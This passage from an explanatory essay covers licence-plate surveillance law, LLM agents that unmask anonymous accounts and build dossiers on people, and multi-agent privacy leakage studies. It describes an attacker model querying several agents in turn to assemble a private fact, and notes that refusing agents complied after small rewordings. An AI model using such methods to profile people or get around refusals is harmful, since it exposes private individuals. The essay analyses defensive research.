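Earlier in August, the Washington Post had counted at least fifty officers charged with or accused of misusing Flock's cameras, in many cases to stalk women. On 13 August, a few days before WIRED's report, Flock's chief executive had announced new safeguards, including default limits on how long data is kept and reviews by administrators. By the end of 2026, police customers will also have to adopt a tool that flags suspicious searches. Many of the changes work only if customers enforce them, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. They also address a different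 problem from the one the ACLU raised. The tool may catch an officer who keeps looking up a former partner's plate, but a search for a pattern can expose thousands of drivers even when the officer follows every rule.

By the time of WIRED's report, several police agencies had already cut ties with Flock, and people across the country had vandalised or stolen its cameras. One town in Minnesota had lost all its cameras overnight, and its police department did not plan to replace them.

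### The mosaic theory

American courts have argued for years over whether many observations that are each lawful can together amount to a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct one. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police had not conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to follow a car on one journey, because drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another. The Court left open whether the same rule would apply if police used such methods as a dragnet.

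Under the *mosaic theory*, a long series of observations can be a search even if no single observation is. The name comes from national security cases in which the government argued for keeping harmless-looking facts secret because an enemy could piece them together. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington used the same reasoning to rule against the government. Police had tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. The court distinguished this from following a car once for two reasons. A stranger might see any one of a person's trips, but practically nobody would see all of them for a month. A month of trips also reveals things that no single trip does. The court observed that someone who knew a woman had visited a gynaecologist would learn little about her from that alone, but much more if she went to a baby supply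 shop a few weeks later.

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the justices ruled against the police on the narrower ground that officers had physically attached the tracker to the car. But five of the nine indicated in separate opinions that long-term tracking could be a search in itself.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) came closer to adopting the theory. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant, containing 12,898 points, or about 100 a day. De Montjoye and colleagues had studied the same general kind of records. The Court held, five to four, that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, and that obtaining seven days of such records is a search.

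A federal appeals court considered aerial surveillance of an entire city in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Planes had photographed about 90% of Baltimore once a second during the day, and the police kept the pictures for 45 days. The city argued that the pictures on their own could not identify anyone or follow them from day to day, because each person appeared only as a dot and recording stopped every night. The court disagreed by eight votes to seven, partly because police could combine the dots with auxiliary knowledge, such as where people lived and what cameras and plate readers on the ground had recorded.

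### Plate readers in court and the problem of how much is too much

Plate readers are harder to judge because they record a car only where there is a camera. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court of Massachusetts accepted that a large enough network could invade privacy as the mosaic theory describes, but it ruled for the police because the case involved only four cameras on two bridges. The judges admitted they could not say exactly how detailed a picture would be too much.

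Federal judges reached opposite conclusions about warrantless Flock searches in the autumn of 2026. In October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a search that a deputy had run without a warrant, apparently only because the car had a California plate. The search returned more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". Flock expects a higher court to overturn the decision, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026).

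In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and refused to exclude plate reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis relied on the older principle that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Neither judge's ruling binds other courts.

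Commentators disagree about which way the law is heading. The title of Reason magazine's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) indicates that the magazine thought challenges still faced long odds even after the Oklahoma decision. A month later, and before the Alabama ruling, the law professor Matthew Tokson read the recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026).

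Critics of the mosaic theory object that courts cannot say when a collection of lawful observations becomes a search. In *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that four weeks of tracking was surely too long, without saying when it had become so. In *Carpenter*, the Court settled on seven days because the FBI had asked one phone company for that many, although the company had produced only two. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in dissent why the line should be at seven days instead of ten, three or one. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had already asked, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), which observations a court should add together, whether only those recorded by one method or everything the police had learned about a person by any means.

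Camera networks make these questions harder because the number of sightings doesn't determine how much they reveal. *Carpenter* involved about 100 location points a day and the Oklahoma case fewer than two, so a judge who counted points would see little resemblance between them. Yet two sightings a day can reveal a great deal if they place someone's car outside a clinic and a union office. The findings on uniqueness don't provide a threshold either, because they show how few points it takes to identify someone, and a license plate already does that. The mosaic theory concerns how much a record reveals about someone's life, which depends on where the cameras are.

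An officer also can't know before searching whether the database holds two sightings of a car or two hundred. Under a rule based on the number of sightings, the officer would learn only afterwards whether the search had needed a warrant. Courts could avoid this with a fixed rule, such as requiring a warrant for any search that covers more than a certain number of days. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but officers could follow it.

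Even a rule based on a fixed number of days would not work well for the pattern searches in OS Investigate. In the mosaic cases, courts consider how much the police collected about one person. A search for every car that visited three shops in three days uses only a little of each driver's record, but it searches the records of everyone who drove past the cameras.

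## AI agents that identify people from scattered traces

Police can search a camera network because one company keeps all the sightings on its servers. Online information about a person is more scattered. It may include an old forum post, a list of prize winners on a university's website and a friend's photographs of a party. Anyone can view these traces, but for most people they have stayed private in practice, because finding and connecting them took more work than anyone would spend on an ordinary person.

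American law calls this protection *practical obscurity*, and European law recognises something similar. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The notice was public, but the court held that a search engine can interfere with privacy by bringing public facts together. The mosaic theory applies much the same reasoning to a person's movements.

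### Earlier studies with structured data

Practical obscurity failed first for data that came in neat columns. Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans is less surprising once one counts the combinations. Take an invented zip code with 8,000 residents, whose birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,400 combinations of birth date and gender, so a resident has an 87% chance of sharing theirs with nobody. (Real zip codes vary widely in size, so the exact agreement is luck.)

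In 2008, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that people's taste in films can identify them too. Netflix had released customers' film ratings without names for a contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov linked some of these records to public profiles on the film website IMDb, needing only a handful of film preferences per person.

In 2008, a computer could compare two lists of ratings, but it could not tell from rambling forum posts whether two accounts belonged to the same person. Lermen and colleagues explain that anonymous accounts stayed mostly safe because identifying their owners required skilled investigators, who saved the effort for important targets.

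### Matching accounts with language models

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, remove this obstacle. Such a test is hard to design because a researcher who names the owner of a truly anonymous account usually can't check the answer, and a correct answer may harm the owner. The team therefore built three datasets for which they already knew the true matches.

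The first test used 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The software then had to find each person's account among about 89,000.

The second dataset covered 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each person's two sets of posts as if they came from different people, and the software had to pair them up. The third dataset split people's Reddit comments by date, leaving a year's gap between the earlier and later halves. The software had to match 5,000 earlier halves to the right later halves in a pool of 10,000, which included 5,000 from other people.

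They scored the results by *precision*, the share of proposed matches that are right, and *recall*, the share of all true matches that the software finds. Software that proposes only the most likely matches will have high precision and low recall. The best result was 68% recall at 90% precision. The best older method, adapted from the Netflix study, had recall near 0% at the same precision.

The software found a larger share of people when they had revealed more. In the LinkedIn test with the full pool, recall was 54% at 90% precision and 45% at 99%. In the film test, recall was 8.5% and 2.8% at the same precision levels. Nearly half of the people in the film test had mentioned just one of the same films in both places, and the software found 3% of them at 90% precision. It found 48% of those with ten or more films in common.

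The researchers also gave descriptions of people to AI agents that could search the open web, for $1 to $4 per person. After the researchers had again removed direct identifiers, the agents correctly named 67% of 338 Hacker News users, and 90% of the names they proposed were right. The agents identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users who had discussed their careers on the site.

Only one of the experiments involved people whose names the researchers did not already know. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agents proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct. The researchers could not confirm these identifications, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

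Zhang and Zhang (2026) separately found a similar effect in anonymous reviews. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, they used a language model to pick out texts by the same author from tens of thousands of reviews. Its accuracy was well above chance, which is a worry for academic journals that promise reviewers anonymity.

### What the figures mean for one person

Suppose 1,000 people each have an anonymous account in the pool, and someone searches for all of them. At 68% recall and 90% precision, the software would match about 680 people to their own accounts and 76 to somebody else's, and it would propose no match for the other 244. At the LinkedIn test's 45% recall and 99% precision, it would correctly identify about 450 people and match only 4 or 5 to a stranger's account.

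A wrong match in the LinkedIn test attaches a stranger's posts to a named professional. An advertiser can tolerate one wrong match in ten, because each one only wastes an advertisement. At the same error rate, an employer checking job applicants or a government looking for its critics would punish many people for things they never wrote.

A bigger pool contains more people who resemble the right one. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the LinkedIn test with smaller pools:

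| Accounts in the pool | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% |

The extrapolated figures come from a straight line that they fitted to the measured ones:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of accounts. Each tenfold increase in the pool costs about 9 percentage points, so a large site protects its users much less than its size suggests. The last row rests on a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested, and it could be far off. Their Reddit test by date gave a lower estimate for a million accounts, about 35%.

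### When most people have no account to find

All of these figures assume that everyone the software looks for has an account in the pool. In practice, someone with a list of employees may not know whether any of them has ever posted on the forum. Precision then depends on how many of them have:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people on the list who have an account in the pool, and R is the recall. W is the share of people with an account in the pool for whom the software picks a wrong account, and F is the share of people without one for whom it picks an account anyway.

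Suppose a search matches 60% of people who have an account to the right one (R) and 3% to a wrong one (W), and also matches 2% of people who have no account to someone else's (F). If everyone on the list has an account, precision is 95%. If only 1 person in 100 has one, precision falls to 23%, because false matches for the other 99 outnumber the right ones. To raise it, the person searching would have to set a stricter threshold and accept fewer matches.

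Lermen and colleagues report that their software could find at least 9% of true matches at 90% precision even if only 1 person in 10,000 had one. This estimate is much less certain than it sounds, because the formula requires a false-match rate, F, of about one in a million or lower, and they tested only about 5,000 people without a match. The software must have made no false matches among them at the chosen threshold, since even one would have put F at 1 in 5,000. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, a test of this size would still show no false matches more than a third of the time, and precision would be about 4%, not 90%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare.

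### Dossiers on volunteers

Three of the same researchers worked on the December 2026 study by Paleka and colleagues. In this study, the agent started with the person's identity and had to find out as much as possible about them. It used only sources that anyone can query online, some for a fee.

About 140 people agreed to let the agent investigate them, and 89 read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% saw at least one fact they thought would have been extremely hard to find, and 27% thought the information could do serious harm. They estimated that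 a person would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work.

In a second experiment, Paleka and colleagues compared the agent with three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The researchers wrote 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering topics such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. They spent about four hours on each case, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly, including 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered.

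The volunteers' guess of 30 hours gives a similar ratio. At the investigators' rate, that would cost about $2,160, roughly 22 times the price of a dossier. Volunteers know their own lives but not how investigators work, so the experiment with real investigators is better evidence, even though it covered only seven people.

The dossiers also contained mistakes, and 97% of the volunteers found at least one. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3% of the statements were false, but a dossier with 100 statements, each with a 3% chance of being false, would contain at least one error 95% of the time. Most of the errors were probably trivial. In one case the agent mistook a Facebook account for a family's cat as belonging to a volunteer's sister. But 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, adds that evaluators thought 13% of the false statements could cause serious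 harm. The agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Readers may well believe a false statement like this if they have just checked ten others in the dossier and found them true.

### How far the results apply to other people

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so removing their names afterwards doesn't make their posts resemble those of someone who has been careful all along. Lermen and colleagues accept that such accounts are much easier to identify than most anonymous ones. Splitting one Reddit account in two avoids this problem, but someone with a secret second account may use it for different subjects and in a different tone. The film test also excluded anyone whose two sets of posts had no film in common. The test by date used only people with at least 200 comments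 over three years or more, which gave the software plenty of text to compare.

Lermen and colleagues reply that the choice of people may inflate recall, but that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other people. There is no obvious reason why software that abstains when unsure would guess wrongly more often about a cautious person. This seems plausible, but precision could fall even if the rate of wrong guesses stayed the same. In the LinkedIn test at 90% precision, the software was right about 54% of people and wrong about 6%. If cautious people were ten times harder to find and the wrong guesses stayed at 6%, the software would be right about only 5.4% of them, and more than half of its matches would be false. A stricter threshold could restore precision, but the software would find even fewer people.

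The models may also have seen some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts during training. Memorisation probably doesn't fully explain their results, because they did better when they reasoned for longer. People seem harder to identify from texts that say little about their lives. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which even the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

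The volunteers in the dossier study were unusual too, since people with a lot to hide seldom agree to be investigated. Those who read all 12,800 words and answered the questionnaire may also have had the most interesting dossiers. Antipov notes that the comparison with professionals put the investigators at a disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses or visit places as they would in an ordinary case. The comparison therefore shows that the agent was cheaper at online research, which is only part of an investigator's job.

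None of these limits does much to restore practical obscurity for most people, who post under their own names or take few precautions. The limits matter more for a dissident or whistleblower who has kept an anonymous account strictly separate, but these studies provide little direct evidence about such people.

### Safeguards and legitimate investigations

Lermen and colleagues think the most effective short-term step is for websites to restrict access to their users' data. Sites can limit how quickly anyone collects it, detect automated copying and prevent bulk downloads. These measures would do little about copies people have already made.

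AI companies can train models to refuse requests to identify people, and can monitor how customers use the models. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about both, because each step in identifying someone looks like ordinary work. Their agents sometimes refused, but complied after small changes to the request. A company also cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

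People can post less about themselves, but they have little control over what their relatives and friends post. One volunteer in the dossier study planted false details online. According to 爱范儿, the agent noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be deliberately confusing the trail. Only one of the false details had any effect, raising the cost of the investigation by 5%. This single case doesn't settle whether decoys work, but it is not encouraging.

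Lermen and colleagues described their matching method in some detail but withheld the code, the processed datasets and the web-search agent. Paleka and colleagues did not release their agent either. Lermen and colleagues published their findings because they thought that any moderately skilled person could do the same with existing models, and that users and websites needed to know. Withholding the code makes the work less convenient to copy, but they say it will not stop anyone determined.

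Banning AI from all research of this kind would also block useful investigations. Fraud investigators and people who trace forced labour look for connections between records that seem unrelated. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), researchers interviewed 14 people about AI tools, including several who work on modern slavery. One had a background in law enforcement and discussed investigations that link administrative and financial records. Journalists have similar needs. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes how a BBC team used AI agents, under human supervision, to sift ten thousand Russian social media posts for an investigation of a nationalist vigilante movement.

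An AI model can't easily tell such a journalist from a stalker who claims to be one. After seeing what the agent could do, 42% of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse requests to profile people, 14% thought they should usually help, and the rest held neither view. A company could reasonably ask for more evidence of purpose when the target is a private person than when it is a public movement or a firm, but someone would have to check that evidence.

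### Why one agent is enough

A single AI agent can identify people from the public web, so this is not a capability that requires agents to pool their observations. The observations did come from different sites. Hacker News had a person's opinions and LinkedIn had their name, and neither site's records were enough to make the match. But the web already made both available to anyone with a browser, so the agents didn't need to exchange anything. The web works like the shared memory that Halpern and Moses described.

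*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a system in which four specialised agents divide the work of building a profile of a person from the person's online activity, though a single agent could do all four jobs in turn.

Many copies of the agent can compile dossiers on many people at once. By the volunteers' estimate, dossiers on 1,000 people would take an investigator 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work, and cost over $2 million. The agent's dossiers would cost $100 each, or $100,000 in total, and with enough copies they could all be ready in about the time it takes to make one. Few organisations would pay $2 million to learn about everyone who signed a petition, but many could afford $100,000. Practical obscurity depended on the high cost of investigation, so a fleet of agents can destroy it without learning anything about any one person that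 a single agent could not.

A single-model evaluation can therefore detect the ability if the tester gives the model web access and enough money to spend. With $16 per person, the agent in the dossier study would have looked about as good as a professional with four hours, while with $70 it was clearly better. A tester also needs to measure the cost per person and the rate of false statements, since these determine how many people someone could investigate and how many the mistakes would hurt. A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, and a model that refuses a direct request may still carry out each part of the work. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to test for intrusive investigations of ordinary people before they release a model, as they already do for cyberattacks.

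Organisations that publish anonymised data can test it themselves before release. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), testers tried to link search records to named people using public information about them, then sent the proposed matches to Google's parent company, Alphabet, for verification. This verification solves the problem that Lermen and colleagues had with the interviews, where nobody with the original records confirmed the names. The test also covers people who never chose to link their accounts, so the result is more relevant to the rest of the population.

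Tests on public data cannot measure what agents might work out from information that only some of them are allowed to see. For example, one assistant may have access to a person's calendar and another to their employer's travel bookings, and neither can find the other's records by searching the web.

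## Private facts divided among several AI agents

A company may divide its records among several AI agents, with one handling customer accounts, another orders and a third insurance claims, so that a mistake by any one of them exposes only part of what the company knows about a customer. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests how much protection this gives when someone questions the agents one after another.

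In the paper's main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, a second has a record of what each customer has bought, and a third has insurance claims that connect products with health conditions. Someone asks each agent a question that seems harmless. Together, the answers show that a customer named John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, and that his insurance claims list no heart condition. John is apparently checking himself for a heart problem that no doctor has diagnosed. This is only a guess, since he may have bought both for his mother, but an employer or insurer might act on it anyway.

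### What counts as compositional leakage

Patil and colleagues use the term *compositional privacy leakage* for cases where several answers together disclose a private fact that none of them reveals alone. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, classifies a leak as inference if someone can deduce the private fact from a single answer, and as composition if it takes two or more.

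In the formal model of Patil and colleagues, the attacker draws inferences from the answers received so far and from auxiliary knowledge, such as public information or a rough idea of how the company is organised. The agents can't see this knowledge, so they can't tell how close the attacker is to the private fact. If the attacker has already read John's name and customer number off a parcel, the agent that guards the names can't protect him, because the other two agents' answers are enough to work out the private fact.

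The three agents had what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge of John's purchases and medical record from the start. They never shared their information with each other. The person questioning them combined their answers, so a group of agents can leak a fact that no agent in the group ever learns.

A single agent can also leak a fact bit by bit. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that answer questions in two to seven steps, alternating between private documents and web searches. Someone who could see the searches might piece together what the private documents contain, even if no single search revealed much.

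### An attacker with the right plan

Patil and colleagues wrote 119 scenarios with invented data, balanced between harmful and harmless inferences. They split each scenario's data into tables and gave each agent one, so no agent had the whole answer. The agents knew what kinds of records the others held but not what was in them. The harmless tasks also required combining answers from several agents, as a company might do to spot duplicate insurance claims. An agent that refused every request would therefore protect privacy perfectly but fail the harmless tasks.

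The attacker was always the AI model Qwen3-32B, playing a character called Alice. In one scenario, Alice wants to know which employees took company-funded flights to Honolulu. She starts with travel notes that list employees only by number. She asks one agent how these employees paid, a second what their names and departments are, and a third who approved the trips. She identifies Jane Smith of the marketing department, who flew on a company voucher.

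A real attacker would first have to work out which agent to ask for what. Patil and colleagues gave Alice a correct plan in every scenario, so she could fail only while carrying it out, for instance if an agent refused or she misread an answer. They say the result approximates an upper bound on leakage, since attackers who had to find their own plan would sometimes choose a bad one. The bound applies only to planning. A more capable model with the same plan might ask better questions or draw better conclusions, and so do more damage than Qwen3-32B did.

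### What the defending agents blocked

The researchers tested three models as defenders, with several kinds of help. In the simplest condition, each agent reasoned step by step about the question, using only its own data. In the second, the researchers also told each agent which combination of records was dangerous. In the third, they also showed it the asker's earlier questions.

The more elaborate defences used all this information. In one, the agent first tried to work out what the asker already knew and wanted. This is called a *theory of mind* defence, after the psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds. In another, a single agent voted several times on whether to answer, and refused if any vote was no. In the last, the agents shared their histories with the asker, and any one of them could veto an answer.

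Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful attempts that failed, then the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| The same, told the dangerous combination | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| The same, also shown earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
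| Reasoning about the asker's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent voting several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared histories and a veto | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With plain step-by-step reasoning, Qwen and Gemini blocked about a third of the harmful attempts, but this probably overstates how well they protected the private facts. Patil and colleagues count an attempt as blocked whenever Alice fails to reach the private fact, whatever the reason. Harmless tasks failed just as often with these two models (31.1% and 34.1% of the time), so ordinary mistakes could explain all of the apparent protection. There is no sign that either model distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones. GPT-5 did, since Alice failed in 70.5% of the harmful attempts, while only 36.4% of the harmless tasks failed.

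When the agents reasoned about the asker's aims, the share of harmful attempts they blocked rose to between 89% and 97%. In the Honolulu case, they let Alice see who had flown but refused to tell her about payments, names or approvals. However, only 53% to 62% of harmless tasks succeeded. These failures would matter more in a real company than in the test, because nearly all the questions there would be innocent. Going by Gemini's figures, if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, switching from plain reasoning to this defence would stop about 0.6 more harmful attempts per 1,000 requests, and about 130 more harmless requests would fail.

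Shared histories and a veto did better on this count. The agents blocked 86% to 90% of harmful attempts and still completed 66% to 70% of harmless tasks, slightly more than with plain reasoning. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because a rate near 70% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, even if it rests on all 119 scenarios. The researchers also counted how often a defence handled both halves of a matched pair correctly, allowing the harmless task to succeed and stopping the harmful one. The best result was 62%, for Gemini with shared histories.

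GPT-5 hardly needed the elaborate defences. Given the dangerous combination of facts and the earlier questions, it blocked 92% of harmful attempts by ordinary reasoning and completed about as many harmless tasks as before. Better models may be able to protect people with simpler methods, provided someone specifies what to look for.

The instructions for the theory of mind and veto defences named the risky combination and said that an asker could safely have part of it. A real company would find such instructions hard to write. If it has 20 kinds of records, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, and someone would have to decide in advance which are dangerous. The insurance example shows how easily they could miss one, since few people would think to list shopping records as a clue to heart risk. The danger also depends on what outsiders already know, and the company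 can't list that.

### Defenders who pool the facts themselves

The veto defence can stop an outsider from combining the facts, but the agents reveal most of them to one another in the process. To notice that Alice is collecting a dangerous set of facts, the agents share a record of what she has asked and what they have told her. In the insurance example, the agent with the claims would read in this record that a certain customer is called John and has bought a blood pressure monitor. It could then compare this with its own data and reach the conclusion that the company wanted to keep from everyone.

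Patil and colleagues limit the damage by leaving each agent's own table out of the shared record, which contains only questions and the answers agents have already given. But a thief who broke into one agent would still find that agent's table and the fragments the others had released, which the separation between agents was supposed to prevent.

The single agent that voted several times, without sharing histories with its peers, still blocked 81% to 97% of harmful attempts. For Qwen and Gemini, sharing histories mainly helped harmless tasks, raising their success rate by 13 and 9 percentage points respectively. For GPT-5, it barely raised that rate but increased the share of harmful attempts blocked by 7 points. A company might reasonably decide that these gains don't justify a common record of sensitive answers. It could also share only the kinds of questions people have asked, which would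 reveal less but give the agents less information.

### Agents that tell each other too much

The defences above assume that agents share their data only when asked. *AgentLeak*, a benchmark published in February 2026 by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, suggests that they often share it unasked. The researchers had noticed a scheduling agent that gave the user an appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, a leak that no one would have found by checking only the confirmation.

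The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, but the agents need only 3 of them for their task. The researchers counted a leak whenever one of the other fields appeared where it didn't belong. They identified seven channels through which private data can leak: the final answer, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data that tools return, shared memory, logs and saved files. The main results cover the final answer, the messages and the shared memory.

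El Yagoubi and colleagues ran five models on every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator gives work to another agent. After excluding 21 failed or incomplete runs, they had 4,979 records, or traces, each covering both versions.

| Where private data leaked | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
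| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The pair's final answers leaked private data less often than the single agent's, so the pair looked safer to the user. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that part of this improvement may come from the more structured instructions given to the pair. Inside the system, the pair leaked much more. In 41.7% of all traces, the final answer was clean but private data had leaked in a message or in memory. Since 68.9% of traces had any leak, a check of final answers would miss about three fifths of the leaking traces. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all traces, including those with no leak.

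Half of the scenarios had no attacker, and messages leaked private data in 69% of those, compared with 66% under the strongest attacks, so attacks were not the main cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked private data in 28% of its message exchanges and Mistral Large in 96%, but all five models leaked more in messages than in final answers.

In a separate set of harder scenarios, filtering final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but did not affect leaks through internal channels. The researchers then built a prototype that also filtered messages and memory. It reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

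These leaks mostly happen because agents share more than they need to, and El Yagoubi and colleagues don't claim that each one is a breach. A leak may do no harm if the second agent is trustworthy and nobody reads the messages. But oversharing undermines the purpose of keeping records apart. An attacker who wants John's name, purchases and claims has to question three agents if each holds only its own table, but perhaps only one if they have been sending each other complete files.

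### Whether anyone could piece the facts together

AgentLeak didn't test whether someone could work out a private fact from other facts. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested this in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, using 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios and groups of two to ten agents. They examined pairs of agents that had each seen part of the conversation but not the private fact, and checked whether the two views together revealed the fact. They found no cases in 172,949 pairs. An AI judge had flagged 503, but the researchers found no evidence of the true value in 443 of these, and in the other 60 one agent had already seen it.

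This evidence against compositional leakage is weaker than it looks, because the material made such a leak unlikely. Many of AgentLeak's private facts are randomly generated, such as social security numbers, and nobody can deduce a random number from a person's other records. Patil and colleagues built every scenario so that the facts would reveal something private when combined. Their scenarios also often needed three or four sources, while Ogundoyin and Ikram combined only two. Neither study measures how often a real company's records would reveal private facts when combined, which one would need to know to judge the risk.

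Ogundoyin and Ikram found that private facts spread further in larger groups. The share of scenarios with some leak stayed between 61% and 63% whatever the arrangement, but when they added agents to the original two, private data reached one of the added agents in up to 52% of scenarios. The software that connects the agents mattered even more than their number. With the same model and tasks, private data leaked in 43% of cases under one widely used framework and 0.3% under another.

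They also built a filter that checks whether each message's recipient is allowed to see its contents. It removed most improper disclosures and kept 94% of the permitted ones, compared with 21% for a filter that blacks out everything sensitive. This kind of filter suits the problem AgentLeak describes, but it would do little for John, because each agent was allowed to give the answer it gave.

### How leaks add up along a chain

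Some systems pass a request along a line of agents, each working on the previous one's output. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) examines how much the final output of such a chain can reveal about the private data of all the agents in it. The paper uses *mutual information*, which measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit corresponds to halving the list of suspects once in the earlier town example.

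Suppose there are N agents. Each has a secret S that is independent of the others' secrets, and the output O of each agent reveals at most ε (epsilon) about its own secret, a limit often called a privacy budget. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that the final output then reveals at most

(2^N − 1) × ε

about all the secrets together. For five agents, this is 31 times the limit for one. In their formula, the first agent's leak counts 16 times and the last agent's only once, so they recommend the strictest protection at the start of the chain.

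The bound is correct, but it is far higher than it needs to be. What the final output reveals about all the secrets has two parts:

I(O_N; S_1, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S_1, …, S_(N−1) | S_N)

I stands for mutual information, and the bar means "for someone who already knows". The first part is what the output reveals about the last agent's own secret, which is at most ε. The second is what the output reveals about the earlier secrets. This cannot exceed what the previous output revealed about them, because the last agent learned about them only from that output and its own secret is unrelated to them. The same argument applies to each earlier agent in turn, so the total is at most N × ε. For five agents, the limit is 5ε instead of 31ε. The published proof already contains every assumption and step used here, but it reaches the larger figure because it splits the total in a different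 order. Each agent's leak counts once, so the theory gives no reason to protect the first agent more than the last.

In the paper's experiments, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained chains of two to five small models on medical and financial questions and estimated how much each agent's output revealed about that agent's own secret. The estimates don't settle the matter, because the theorem takes that quantity as fixed and limits the leak from the whole chain. For one model on the medical questions, the average rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. The rise is still a warning about long chains, especially because the fourth agent's job was to remove private information and the fifth's was to check the result. An attacker who tried to guess the secrets failed 42% of the time with two agents and 21% with five.

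Penalising these leaks during training reduced the average in the same chains to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five, but the share of ordinary questions answered correctly also fell by 6 percentage points.

Even the smaller bound applies only when an attacker sees just the final output of a chain and the agents' secrets are unrelated. Limits on what each agent reveals can fail completely when an attacker sees several outputs and the data behind them are connected. Suppose one agent holds a random number from a very wide range, and another holds someone's salary plus that number. Either figure alone reveals almost nothing about the salary, but anyone who has both can subtract the first from the second to find it. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri are right that limits on single agents don't guarantee the privacy of the whole system, though their theorem is not the best reason to believe it. John's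 case is a milder version of the same problem.

### Newer models

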